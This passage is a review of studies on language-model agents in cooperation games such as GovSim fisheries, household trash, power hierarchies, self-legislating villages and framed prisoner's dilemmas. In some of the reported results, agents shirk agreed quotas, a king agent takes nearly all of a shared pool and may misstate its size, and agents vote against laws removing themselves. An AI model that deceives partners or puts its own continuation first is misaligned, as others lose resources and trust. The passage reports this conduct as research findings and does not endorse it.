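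The effect of stating a limit in the prompt does not show that agents are disposed to cooperate either. An agent might take 10 tons because it cares about the group, because a full lake will earn it more over time, or because 10 is the only candidate answer in the prompt. Stating a false limit would help distinguish these explanations. If the prompt gave the limit as 15 tons when the lake could sustain only 10, an agent that copied the number would overfish, while one that checked the arithmetic would not.

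### Household trash and Japanese prompts

Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with something nobody wants, trash that accumulates in a house shared by five people. Each month the housemates decide how much to take out, which takes their own time and resources, and a landlord announces how much each one removed. The house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units.

Eight models that had failed in the fishery version played this one. Five of them survived all three runs: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-7B survived one run and averaged 11.0 months. Mistral-7B never reached the twelfth month and averaged 8.0, and Qwen2.5-0.5B failed at once. The three models that had sustained the fishery also kept the house habitable.

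Curvo and colleagues describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent and connect the reversal to loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But loss aversion does not clearly predict more cleaning, because taking out trash is a certain loss for whoever does it, and most of the benefit goes to the other four.

The two games also differ in which mistakes are fatal. The selfish act is to take a lot in the fishery but to do nothing in the house, so an agent that takes no fish or removes a lot of trash harms only itself. Five agents who each answer "20" destroy a full lake, but the same answers would remove 100 units of trash. A model that gives large round numbers in both games, without considering anyone's interests, could look greedy in the fishery and public-spirited in the house.

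Suppose that leftover trash doubles each month, as the fish do, and that the house contains 60 units. The group must remove more than 10 units, or just over 2 each, to stay below 100 next month, and removing more is always safe. In a lake with 60 tons of fish, by contrast, the group must take no more than 30 to keep the stock from shrinking, and taking 56 makes the stock collapse. The paper gives neither the starting amount of trash nor the full instructions, so the difficulty of the first move is unknown.

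In a closer match to the fishery, each agent would choose how much trash to leave for the others. Leaving 20 units would have to benefit the agent as much as catching 20 tons of fish does, and damage the house as much as that catch damages the lake. The reversal is strong evidence that a fishery score does not predict behaviour in a differently described commons, but without such a match it can't show that the description alone caused the change.

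Agents in groups that survived also shirked a good deal. In one run with DeepSeek-V3, the agents had agreed to remove at least 15 units each per month. At their sixth discussion, they learned that all five had fallen short, removing between 7 and 14 units. They lowered the minimum to 12 and proposed that one volunteer a month, in rotation, remove 5 more. The same model's agents never discussed rotation in the fishery, where each caught close to 10 tons every month. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the idea from how people share household chores.

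Translating the fishery prompts into Japanese made no significant difference, although Curvo and colleagues had expected that a language associated with a collectivist culture might encourage cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months, GPT-4o lasted eleven instead of twelve, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in the first month.

The catches changed more than the survival times did. DeepSeek-V3's efficiency fell from 99.5 to 71.5 per cent, while GPT-4o's rose from 59.4 to 72.8. GPT-4o-mini's agents no longer took identical amounts, and their equality score dropped from 100 to 54. The Japanese scores have no measure of variation between runs, so these shifts may be noise. They are still large enough that an unchanged survival time is poor evidence of unchanged behaviour. DeepL produced the translation, and a Japanese speaker reviewed only part of it, so differences in wording could also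 have caused the shifts.

### Groups of different models

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models that preserved the lake with GPT-4o-mini, which did not, and ran each combination three times:

| Group | Surviving runs (of 3) | Mean survival time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 12.0 months | 79.9% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 6.3 months | 35.9% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.0 month | 20.0% |
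| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.3 months | 19.7% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 3.7 months | 26.9% |

In one of the successful runs, the four DeepSeek agents each caught 10 tons in the first month and the GPT-4o-mini agent, Luke, caught 20. One of the DeepSeek agents asked him why. He replied that he had been trying to balance a large catch against the future of the lake, and he supported a limit. The group agreed on a limit of 10 tons each, and Luke kept to it the next month.

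The agreed limit of 10 tons each was still too high. The first catch of 60 tons had cut the stock to 80, so the safe limit was now 8 tons each, or 40 in all. One agent justified the limit by saying that catching 10 tons each would leave 50, which is true only when the lake is full. The group then caught 46 tons, even though one DeepSeek agent took just 6. The agents later had to fish below the agreed limit to survive.

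A failure to adjust in this way could explain the poor result with GPT-4-turbo, whose groups had achieved 100 per cent efficiency on their own. If all five agents take 10 tons a month after the first catch of 60, the lake shrinks from 80 tons to 60 and then to 20, and collapses in month four. The mixed groups with GPT-4-turbo lasted 3.7 months on average. Only these groups tested whether the agents would take less from a smaller stock, because a group of identical agents can play perfectly by taking 10 tons each from a full lake every month.

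Curvo and colleagues conclude that stronger models can guide weaker ones through conversation. GPT-4o-mini's change from 20 tons to 10 is consistent with that, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. When GPT-4o-mini played only with copies of itself, the fish stock collapsed before the first discussion, so we don't know what it would have done in a second month. It might have cut its catch after seeing the stock fall, or after talking to other GPT-4o-mini agents. Pairing it with four simple programs that each take 10 tons without talking would show how much the conversation contributed.

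### Stated relationships

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents from the start how they related to one another, whereas the mixed groups had to find out how their partners behaved. A passage in each agent's prompt described every relationship as positive or negative and instructed the agent to take this into account. The passage covered either how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how readily they followed each other's proposals. Every agent saw the same description of the whole group.

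The researchers ran this version of GovSim five times per condition with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They combined the usual measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and to avoiding excessive catches. For each model and type of relationship, they compared groups of three whose relationships were all positive with groups of three whose relationships were all negative. The positive groups did clearly better in ten of the twelve comparisons. The other two results, both from Qwen-3-32B, were uncertain. In one of them, the positive groups scored 21 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 52 points lower to 16 points higher.

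Prompts describing positive relationships did not reliably raise scores above those from a plain prompt that mentioned no relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with both. Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several arrangements, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes improved and sometimes did worse. A test comparing only positive and negative groups would show a large difference, but much of it could come from hostility lowering scores rather than friendliness raising them.

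A stated relationship can be relevant information rather than a surface cue. A fisherman who knows that everyone in the village is on bad terms has reason to expect overfishing. Some groups already differed in the first month, before anyone had spoken, which fits the idea that the relationships changed what agents expected. The relationships could equally have changed how much each agent cared about the others.

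Shen and colleagues also told some agents that every relationship was neutral, and these agents behaved differently from those given no information about relationships. That result is harder to explain by expectations, since a fisherman would assume roughly neutral relationships with strangers. But the neutral passage draws attention to relationships and includes an instruction to consider them, so the two prompts are not quite equivalent.

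Shen and colleagues also tested positive and negative relationships between models in debates, where models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. On factual questions, groups with entirely positive relationships usually ended up less accurate than groups given the plain prompt, and in some conditions they agreed more often but were right less often. The researchers therefore describe the effect as pressure to converge. Agreeing on a catch tends to protect the stock in a fishery, so models that are generally readier to agree can look as if they are inclined to conserve.

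### One agent with more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) changed the rules to give one agent more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each agent can take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains.

Borah played this game in four forms. In the first, the agents are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chooses after seeing what three workers have taken, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also moves last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

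The payoffs create a sharper conflict than the fishery does. An agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. If it takes another $3, it earns $1 more from what it takes and $0.75 less from what is left, a net gain of $0.25, while the other three agents lose $2.25 in total. Within a single round, an agent therefore earns more by taking more, whatever the others do.

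The survival rates over five runs, for six of the eleven models Borah tested, were:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's results show that a good record among equals may not carry over to groups where one agent ranks above the others. Its groups never lost the pool with equal agents or with a boss, but always lost it with a king, after 3.8 rounds on average. Averaged over rounds, the boss took 37.3 per cent of what the workers left and the king took 37.5 per cent of what the peasants left, so the average share does not explain the difference. The king may have taken a very large amount in one round, or the peasants may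 have taken more than the workers did.

Across the eleven models, the pool lasted for less time when the king took more (r = −0.86). Part of this correlation follows from the rules, because a king who empties the pool ends the game. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96 per cent of the remainder on average, and its pool never survived the first round.

With equal agents, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini preserved the pool in every run, although it had depleted the lake in every run of the fishery game. The two games differ in the number of agents, the limit on each catch and the reward for leaving something behind, so the comparison does not show why the outcomes differed. It is still evidence against describing GPT-4o-mini as unable to manage a commons.

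Survival is also an easy standard to meet in this game. Borah adopts GovSim's efficiency measure, which treats taking a total of $60 per round as ideal when the pool is full. But the group earns $80 a round when it takes that much and $120 when it takes nothing. GPT-5's equal groups had perfect efficiency and a total payoff of $925. GPT-4o's groups had an efficiency of 0.81 but earned $1,052, because they left more in the pool. Judged by group payoff, GPT-4o's groups cooperated more.

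Two kings, running on GPT-4o and o3, kept the pool going. In the surviving runs that Borah plots, they took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. Their restraint depended on there being another round, as it would for a player who wanted to keep the pool producing for as long as possible and then take the proceeds.

### Agents that write their own laws

The experimenter decides who has power in Borah's game, whereas Rehm let the agents decide by allowing them to pass binding laws. After each harvest and discussion, an agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. The law can limit catches, impose fines, move money between agents or expel a member. The software tests the program on a copy of the village and shows the voters a summary of its effects. A law that wins a majority applies in every later round.

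The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, neither of which is now its developer's strongest. Each model played five runs per condition, for a total of 40 per condition. Every agent needed 7 tons of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. Expelled agents did not count as starved, so a group could succeed by removing some of its members.

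| Lake | Most the lake can sustain by the end | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 tons | 50 tons a round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 tons | 32.5 tons a round | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 tons | 28 tons a round | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, the power to legislate raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30, a 22.5 percentage point increase in the success rate. The difference was significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Five of the eight models improved and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse.

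Laws made almost no difference in the harshest setting, where one run in 40 succeeded with them and none succeeded without them. The agents could not have solved this problem by restraint alone, because 28 tons feeds four agents but not five. They had to build up savings early, expel someone or let someone starve.

Rehm then made three separate changes to the harshest setting. Letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, and all eleven successful groups reduced their membership. Starting the village with a treasury of 100 units produced the same rate, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, including the weakest, and shared out the reserve. Giving one agent the power to pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

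Voting was the main obstacle. The agents made 2,171 proposals across the three settings. Catch limits made up 46.6 per cent of them, and about a third of those passed. Proposals whose preview named someone to expel made up 16.9 per cent, and only 1.6 per cent of those passed. In seven of the eight models, agents were also less likely to support their own removal law when the preview named them instead of another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 per cent when it named itself.

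To test how presentation affected votes, Rehm had the models vote on altered copies of one law from a run. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

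Wording alone does not explain this, because a removal that may never happen is less severe than an immediate one, and a voter could consistently accept the first and reject the second. The voters evidently understood what the deferred law would do, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation either.

Another experiment, with 5,760 ballots, kept a removal law the same and added one note to the prompt. Some notes stated facts, such as that the expelled agent would die. Others told the voter that it had a duty to the community or that it should act in its own interest. Approval of a law that removed the voter itself ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on the note.

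A note about duty works much like a persona instruction because it tells the agent what to value. A large response to it is evidence that the models' willingness to sacrifice themselves is easy to steer. However, Rehm compared approval of self-removal under five of the notes and found a large effect only when there were too few fish to feed everyone. Under this fatal scarcity, the five approval rates spread over nearly 90 percentage points, compared with at most 9 when fish were plentiful.

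## Framing experiments in which the payoffs stay the same

When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish in GovSim with household trash, they changed the payoffs as well as the description. A cleaner experiment changes only the description. Psychologists and economists ran such experiments on people first, and their results help distinguish a sensible response to framing from a mistake.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

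Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American college students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" with some students and the "Community Game" with others, but the rules and payoffs were the same. About one third of the Wall Street players cooperated in the first round, compared with about two thirds of the Community players. The name also affected cooperation over the whole game, and a second experiment with Israeli pilots produced a similar result.

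People who tried to predict the players' moves expected the game's name to matter far less than it did. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. So for people too, a cooperation rate measured under one name may not hold under another.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) describes two explanations for such results. A name might change people's preferences, so that they care more about cooperating, or it might change their beliefs about what the other player will do.

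The second explanation works only for some kinds of player. Take the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. Defecting gains 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 point if the partner defects, which averages 1 + p. That is positive for every p, so someone who cares only about her own points defects whatever she believes. Now suppose that she dislikes exploiting a cooperator as much as she would dislike losing g points. She cooperates when

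gp ≥ 1 + p, which for g above 1 reduces to p ≥ 1/(g − 1).

If g is 3, she will cooperate only if she believes her partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. A friendly name that raises her estimate from 40 to 60 per cent will change her move without changing her values.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested the two explanations by removing the uncertainty about the partner. People cooperated more in an otherwise neutral prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action. This suggests that the name changed what people expected their partner to do, rather than how much they wanted to cooperate.

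The difference also vanished when the players moved one after the other. The second player has then already seen the first player's move, so there is nothing to guess. The first player still has to predict the reply, but she can use her move to show that she is willing to cooperate. The experiment could have missed a small effect on preferences, but the results fit the belief explanation better.

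The names don't have a fixed meaning, either. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game in which players moved in sequence, and people contributed more under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community", the reverse of the classic result. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This suggests that expectations explain the effect, but it is weaker evidence than removing the partner's choice, because people who already intend to contribute may for that reason predict that others will.

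A player can therefore rationally change her choice when a frame contains information about her partners. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, however, this is true only if she values something besides her own score.

### Four games in five settings

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) compared how payoffs and social setting influence GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it includes games in which cooperation is the selfish choice.

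Each game arranges the same four numbers differently:

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect | Move that earns a player more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 each | 2 for the cooperator, 10 for the defector | 3 each | Always defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 each | 3 for the cooperator, 10 for the defector | 2 each | The opposite of the partner's move |
| Stag hunt | 10 each | 2 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 3 each | The same as the partner's move |
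| Prisoner's delight | 10 each | 3 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 2 each | Always cooperate |

Lorè and Heydari combined these with five settings: a diplomatic summit, a meeting between two chief executives, environmental talks between industry leaders, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model made 6,000 decisions, one in each of 300 runs of the 20 combinations. The prompt asked the model to think step by step but to answer only with "C" or "D", so it could not write out any reasoning.

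To compare the two influences, Lorè and Heydari fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices and measured how much each game and each setting improved the fit. A higher score means a stronger influence:

| Model | Average score of the four games | Average score of the five settings | Score of the friends setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 | 0.161 |
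| LLaMa-2 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.091 |

The game mattered about three times as much as the setting for GPT-4, and the reverse was true for GPT-3.5. LLaMa-2 was in between. But GPT-3.5's scores are all close to zero, so neither the game nor the setting explains much of the variation in its choices. It mostly defected, and it defected often even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does.

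GPT-4 usually cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight, where mutual cooperation pays 10, and defected in the other two games. But when the game was described as being between friends, it cooperated every time in all four. LLaMa-2's choices reflected finer differences between the games, but the setting affected them more. It also cooperated most between friends.

### Thousands of generated stories

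Five settings is a small sample, and a prompt that lists payoffs in points is easy to recognise as a game. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) therefore used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to write stories with the structure of a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The stories covered 60 combinations of ten topics, a real or imaginary world, and two parties who were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances.

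Llama wrote 100 stories for each combination, in batches of ten. After each batch it summarised every story in one line, and the next prompt included these summaries with an instruction to write something different. Robinson and Burden gave Llama the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 but told it not to state them, so the stories describe the consequences in words.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B then chose between decisions A and B in every story. Their instructions told them to consider only the situation described and ignore any future effects. These are some of the cooperation rates by topic, averaged over the three relationships and two kinds of world:

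| Topic | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Business | 67% | 63% | 54% |
| Social events | 66% | 48% | 45% |
| Sporting events | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| US business | 43% | 38% | 30% |

GPT-4o also cooperated more with allies (72 per cent of stories) than with neutral parties (61 per cent) or enemies (44 per cent). Llama's rates were 54, 49 and 40 per cent. Setting the story in the real world or an imaginary one made almost no difference on average, but it made a large difference in some combinations of conditions. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98 per cent of the time in the real world and 37 per cent in an imaginary one.

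Robinson and Burden trained a simple classifier to predict the models' decisions from the topic, relationship, kind of world and order of the options. It predicted 74 per cent of Llama's decisions correctly, 71 per cent of Claude's and 70 per cent of GPT-4o's. Given one cooperative and one selfish decision, it identified the cooperative one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A second classifier, which used a numerical summary of the whole text, did only slightly better, so most of the predictable variation came from those four features.

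A model's behaviour can be predictable and still depend on a surface cue such as the order of the options. Each model received every story twice, with the letters for cooperation and defection swapped. The swap changed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Claude and Llama and 21 per cent for GPT-4o, usually towards less cooperation when the cooperative option came second. Inferences about the other party cannot justify these changes, because the order of the options gives no information about that party.

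The stories raise a different problem, because leaving out the numbers makes it hard to keep the payoffs the same. In one, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loans. If both are strict, they achieve moderate success. If only one is flexible, it gains a short-term boost to its reputation. To match the original payoffs, that boost must be worth more than moderate success, but a reader could easily judge it to be worth less. A model that cooperates may then be choosing the outcome it judges better. Some of the variation between topics could come from Llama writing weaker temptations into some stories than others.

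Even in stories that a model explicitly identified as a prisoner's dilemma, its decisions varied just as much with the framing.

### The same payoffs between friends and between firms

Lorè and Heydari's prisoner's dilemma makes it possible to compare a friendly and a commercial frame with identical numbers. In both versions, mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 2. The prompts differ in these ways:

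| | Business meeting | Chat between friends |
|---|---|---|
| Other player | Head of a firm with neutral relations | A friend |
| Agent's goal | The largest profit for its firm | What is best for the friendship and fits its values |
| Other player's motive | Profit | Preserving the friendship and following their own beliefs |
| What the points measure | Profit | Benefit to the friendship and fit with personal values |
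| GPT-4's choices | Mostly defection | Cooperation in all 300 runs |

The friends prompt provides some information about the agent's partner, since a person who wants to preserve a friendship is more likely to cooperate. But this information alone gives an agent that wants points no reason to cooperate. Defecting gains it 5 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. If the agent thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, its expected gain from defecting is 1 + 4p, which rises as p rises.

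A concern for the pair's total score would not explain GPT-4's behaviour either, because defecting against a friend who is certain to cooperate raises the total from 10 to 12. GPT-4's choices make sense if it disliked exploiting a friend, valued an equal outcome, or was following the prompt's goal of doing what is best for the friendship.

When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it answered that the friendship would matter beyond this one interaction. Strictly, that counts the friendship twice, because the prompt already describes the points as a measure of the friendship's benefit, though a person might reasonably doubt that points could capture everything about a friendship. In the journal version of the study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), they caution that a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced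 its choice.

The generated stories do not show the same contrast. GPT-4o cooperated in 67 per cent of business stories and 66 per cent of stories about social events, while Claude and Llama cooperated more in business stories. The social stories include enemies as well as allies, and the business stories also include allies. A commercial topic evidently does not have to reduce cooperation if the relationship and the goal stay the same.

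### Dilemmas with something moral at stake

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, added moral reasons to cooperate. Nine models played repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, each in a neutral version and three moral ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, these were:

- Two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their monthly earnings, and each decides whether to report truthfully.
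- Two rival AI companies decide whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy.
- Two makers of a household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper one that harms the environment.

In the public goods versions, the agent decided how much to report, or how much to pay towards protecting privacy or making production safe. In half the set-ups, a payoff below a certain level ended the game early. The partner was a program that either always cooperated or always defected, and after each round the agent learned what its partner had done. Backmann and colleagues did not give the agents an explicit goal.

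They measured the share of rounds in which an agent cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and the average share of its money that it contributed in the public goods game. Averaged over all the set-ups, the scores were:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 21.8 |
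| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 28.8 |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral versions, but the size of the increase varied widely. A model's score in the neutral version was also a poor guide to its scores in the moral versions. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored the same in the neutral version but differed by 21 points in the moral versions.

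Most models cooperated most when they had signed a contract, less when the environment was at stake and least when the issue was users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues point out that breaking the contract harms only the other player, whereas failing to cooperate in the other two stories harms outsiders. They suggest that the relationship between the players may explain the order, because the contract is between partners and the other two stories are about competitors. The contract also involves an explicit promise, so the experiment cannot separate loyalty to a partner from keeping one's word.

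All nine models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. This is partly because the public goods game gives credit for partial contributions. GPT-4o's score fell markedly when the researchers counted only full ones. The researchers also suggest that a prisoner's dilemma may make the dishonest option seem acceptable, because it has to list that option and its rewards. If so, behaviour depends on how the options are described as well as on the story around them.

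These shifts do not seem to result from just any change in wording. Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for each of two set-ups in three ways and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The cooperation score changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. The test was small, but that change is much smaller than GPT-4o's 48-point response to the moral stories.

Unlike the order of two options, moral content can give someone a reason to change her choice. Someone who cares about pollution has a reason to choose the safe cleaner that she wouldn't have in a neutral game with the same profits. The results are evidence that several models respond to such reasons, though they do not show whether the response comes from concern about the harm or from recognising a test of ethics. The low scores are also evidence against a strong general disposition to cooperate in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, at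 least in these games.

### Two wordings of one vote

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families with two descriptions of a life-or-death vote. In the first prompt, every living human must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second prompt, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Wang and Zhang say the first wording emphasises the individual's survival and the second emphasises the group's.

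Leaving aside an exact tie, both prompts describe these outcomes:

| | Fewer than half choose B | More than half choose B |
|---|---|---|
| **A voter** | Survives | Survives |
| **B voter** | Dies | Survives |

Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and no model communicated with another. The share choosing B rose from 4.3 per cent with the first prompt to 68.8 per cent with the second:

| Family | Models | Chose B, first prompt | Chose B, second prompt | Shift in percentage points |
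|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Llama | 7 | 0.0% | 85.0% | 85.0 |
| Doubao | 4 | 0.0% | 83.8% | 83.8 |
| Kimi | 3 | 0.0% | 80.0% | 80.0 |
| Claude | 14 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 71.4 |
| Qwen | 15 | 4.7% | 70.7% | 66.0 |
| Grok | 3 | 3.3% | 68.3% | 65.0 |
| GPT | 18 | 8.9% | 71.1% | 62.2 |
| GLM | 8 | 4.4% | 46.3% | 41.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 |

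These percentages count refusals and unusable replies as not choosing B, which understates the shift in some model families. The Claude models gave no usable answer in at least a quarter of trials. Their usable answers were all A with the first prompt and all B with the second.

The differences between families are less certain than the overall shift. Wang and Zhang used a low temperature of 0.1, so the 20 answers from each model are probably nearly identical. Mistral and DeepSeek, the families that shifted most and least, contain only three models each, so one unusual model can move its family's score by 33 points.

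The two prompts also differ in content. The first guarantees that A voters survive, while the second leaves the reader to infer that they survive if A wins and does not specify what happens in a tie. A tie is unlikely to matter in a vote of all humanity, but the missing guarantee could affect a model that answers without working through the possible outcomes.

Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice. Yet everyone survives if everyone chooses A, so this is not a social dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off if all act selfishly. Choosing B helps others only if some of them have also chosen B and need enough B votes to survive. It could reflect a willingness to risk one's life for those voters or a mistaken belief that B is safe.

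A model could answer the two wordings differently because of its beliefs about the other voters. If it assumes that they all read the same prompt and that the second wording makes B more popular, then B becomes safer and more people need protection. Changing its vote could make sense if it cares about those people, but not if it cares only about surviving, because A is at least as safe whatever the others do.

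The prompts asked only for a vote, so the experiment gives no evidence about what the models expected. An exploratory comparison suggests that many did not work through the outcomes. The second prompt raised the share choosing B from 5.4 to 81.1 per cent in replies without a visible reasoning trace, but only from 0.3 to 25.4 per cent in replies with one. Differences between the models that produced the two kinds of reply could explain part of that gap.

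### Which shifts could be inferences about partners

The belief explanation can be checked against the four games that Lorè and Heydari used. Suppose an agent wants only points, and the word "friend" raises its estimate p that the partner will cooperate. It should still defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in the prisoner's delight. In the stag hunt, cooperation pays at least as much as defection when

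10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 5p + 3(1 − p), which reduces to p ≥ 1/6.

In snowdrift, the condition is

5p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 10p + 2(1 − p), which reduces to p ≤ 1/6.

Greater trust should therefore encourage cooperation in the stag hunt and discourage it in snowdrift. GPT-4 cooperated with friends in both games. If it was only trying to maximize points, a better forecast of the friend's move cannot explain both results.

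The difference between allies and enemies in Robinson and Burden's stories is easier to defend. Allies are more likely to cooperate, so an agent that dislikes exploiting cooperators has a reason to treat them differently. Changing the topic from business to US business lowered cooperation by about 24 points in all three models, and it is harder to see what a model could have inferred about its partner from that change. The generator may have written harsher rivalries for the American stories, but then the difference comes from the stories' content rather than the topic label.

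Beliefs about partners are also a poor explanation for a lasting shift in the moral games. The agents saw their partner's move after every round, so they could soon replace any expectation from the story with what they had seen. If the moral story still raised cooperation with a partner who always defected, the more likely cause would be the value the agent placed on honesty, privacy or the environment.

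Experimenters could test this more directly by adapting Ellingsen and colleagues' method. They would tell the agent that a coin toss decides its partner's move and then vary whether the partner is a friend or a business rival. They could also use the dictator game, in which only one player makes a decision, namely how to divide some money. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) used the game to study framing in people for that reason. If a model gave more to a friend than to a rival in this game, its expectations about the other player's move could not be the reason.

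## Tests in which behaviour should not change at all

A new story around a game can give an agent a reason to act differently, since a friend and a rival may not behave alike. Invariance tests mostly avoid this problem. The experimenter changes something that should have no effect, such as the unit of the payoffs or the layout of the prompt, and checks whether the agents still behave the same. Two groups of researchers ran such tests in 2026, and each found at least one model whose cooperation rate changed by more than 60 percentage points.

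### Why the unit of payment should not matter

Han and colleagues took a prisoner's dilemma in which agents try to keep their penalties low, and multiplied every penalty by the same number:

| Outcome | Original penalties | Multiplied by 0.1 | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 0.2 each | 20 each |
| Both defect | 6 each | 0.6 each | 60 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | 10 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | 1 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | 100 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector |

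Let λ be the multiplier and p the probability that the partner cooperates. An agent that cooperates expects a penalty of λ[2p + 10(1 − p)], and an agent that defects expects λ[6(1 − p)]. Defecting in a single round therefore saves

λ(4 − 2p).

This is positive for every positive λ, whatever the agent expects of its partner. The threshold for cooperation in repeated games also stays the same, as in the earlier example with payoffs multiplied by ten. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number never changes what it prefers. The new table describes the same game in different units, like a price given in pence instead of pounds.

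The theorem covers only agents that care about nothing except the stated penalties. Suppose an agent also dislikes defecting as much as it would dislike a penalty of 1, regardless of the numbers in the prompt. If it thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting saves it 3λ on average, so it will cooperate when λ is below one third and defect when λ is above one third. Its behaviour changes with the scale even though its values are consistent.

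Han and colleagues' prompt allows for such fixed motives, because its interrogation story and persona instruction stay the same as the penalties grow. But an agent with a fixed dislike of defecting should cooperate less as the stakes rise, so the direction of any change in cooperation helps to show whether this explanation fits.
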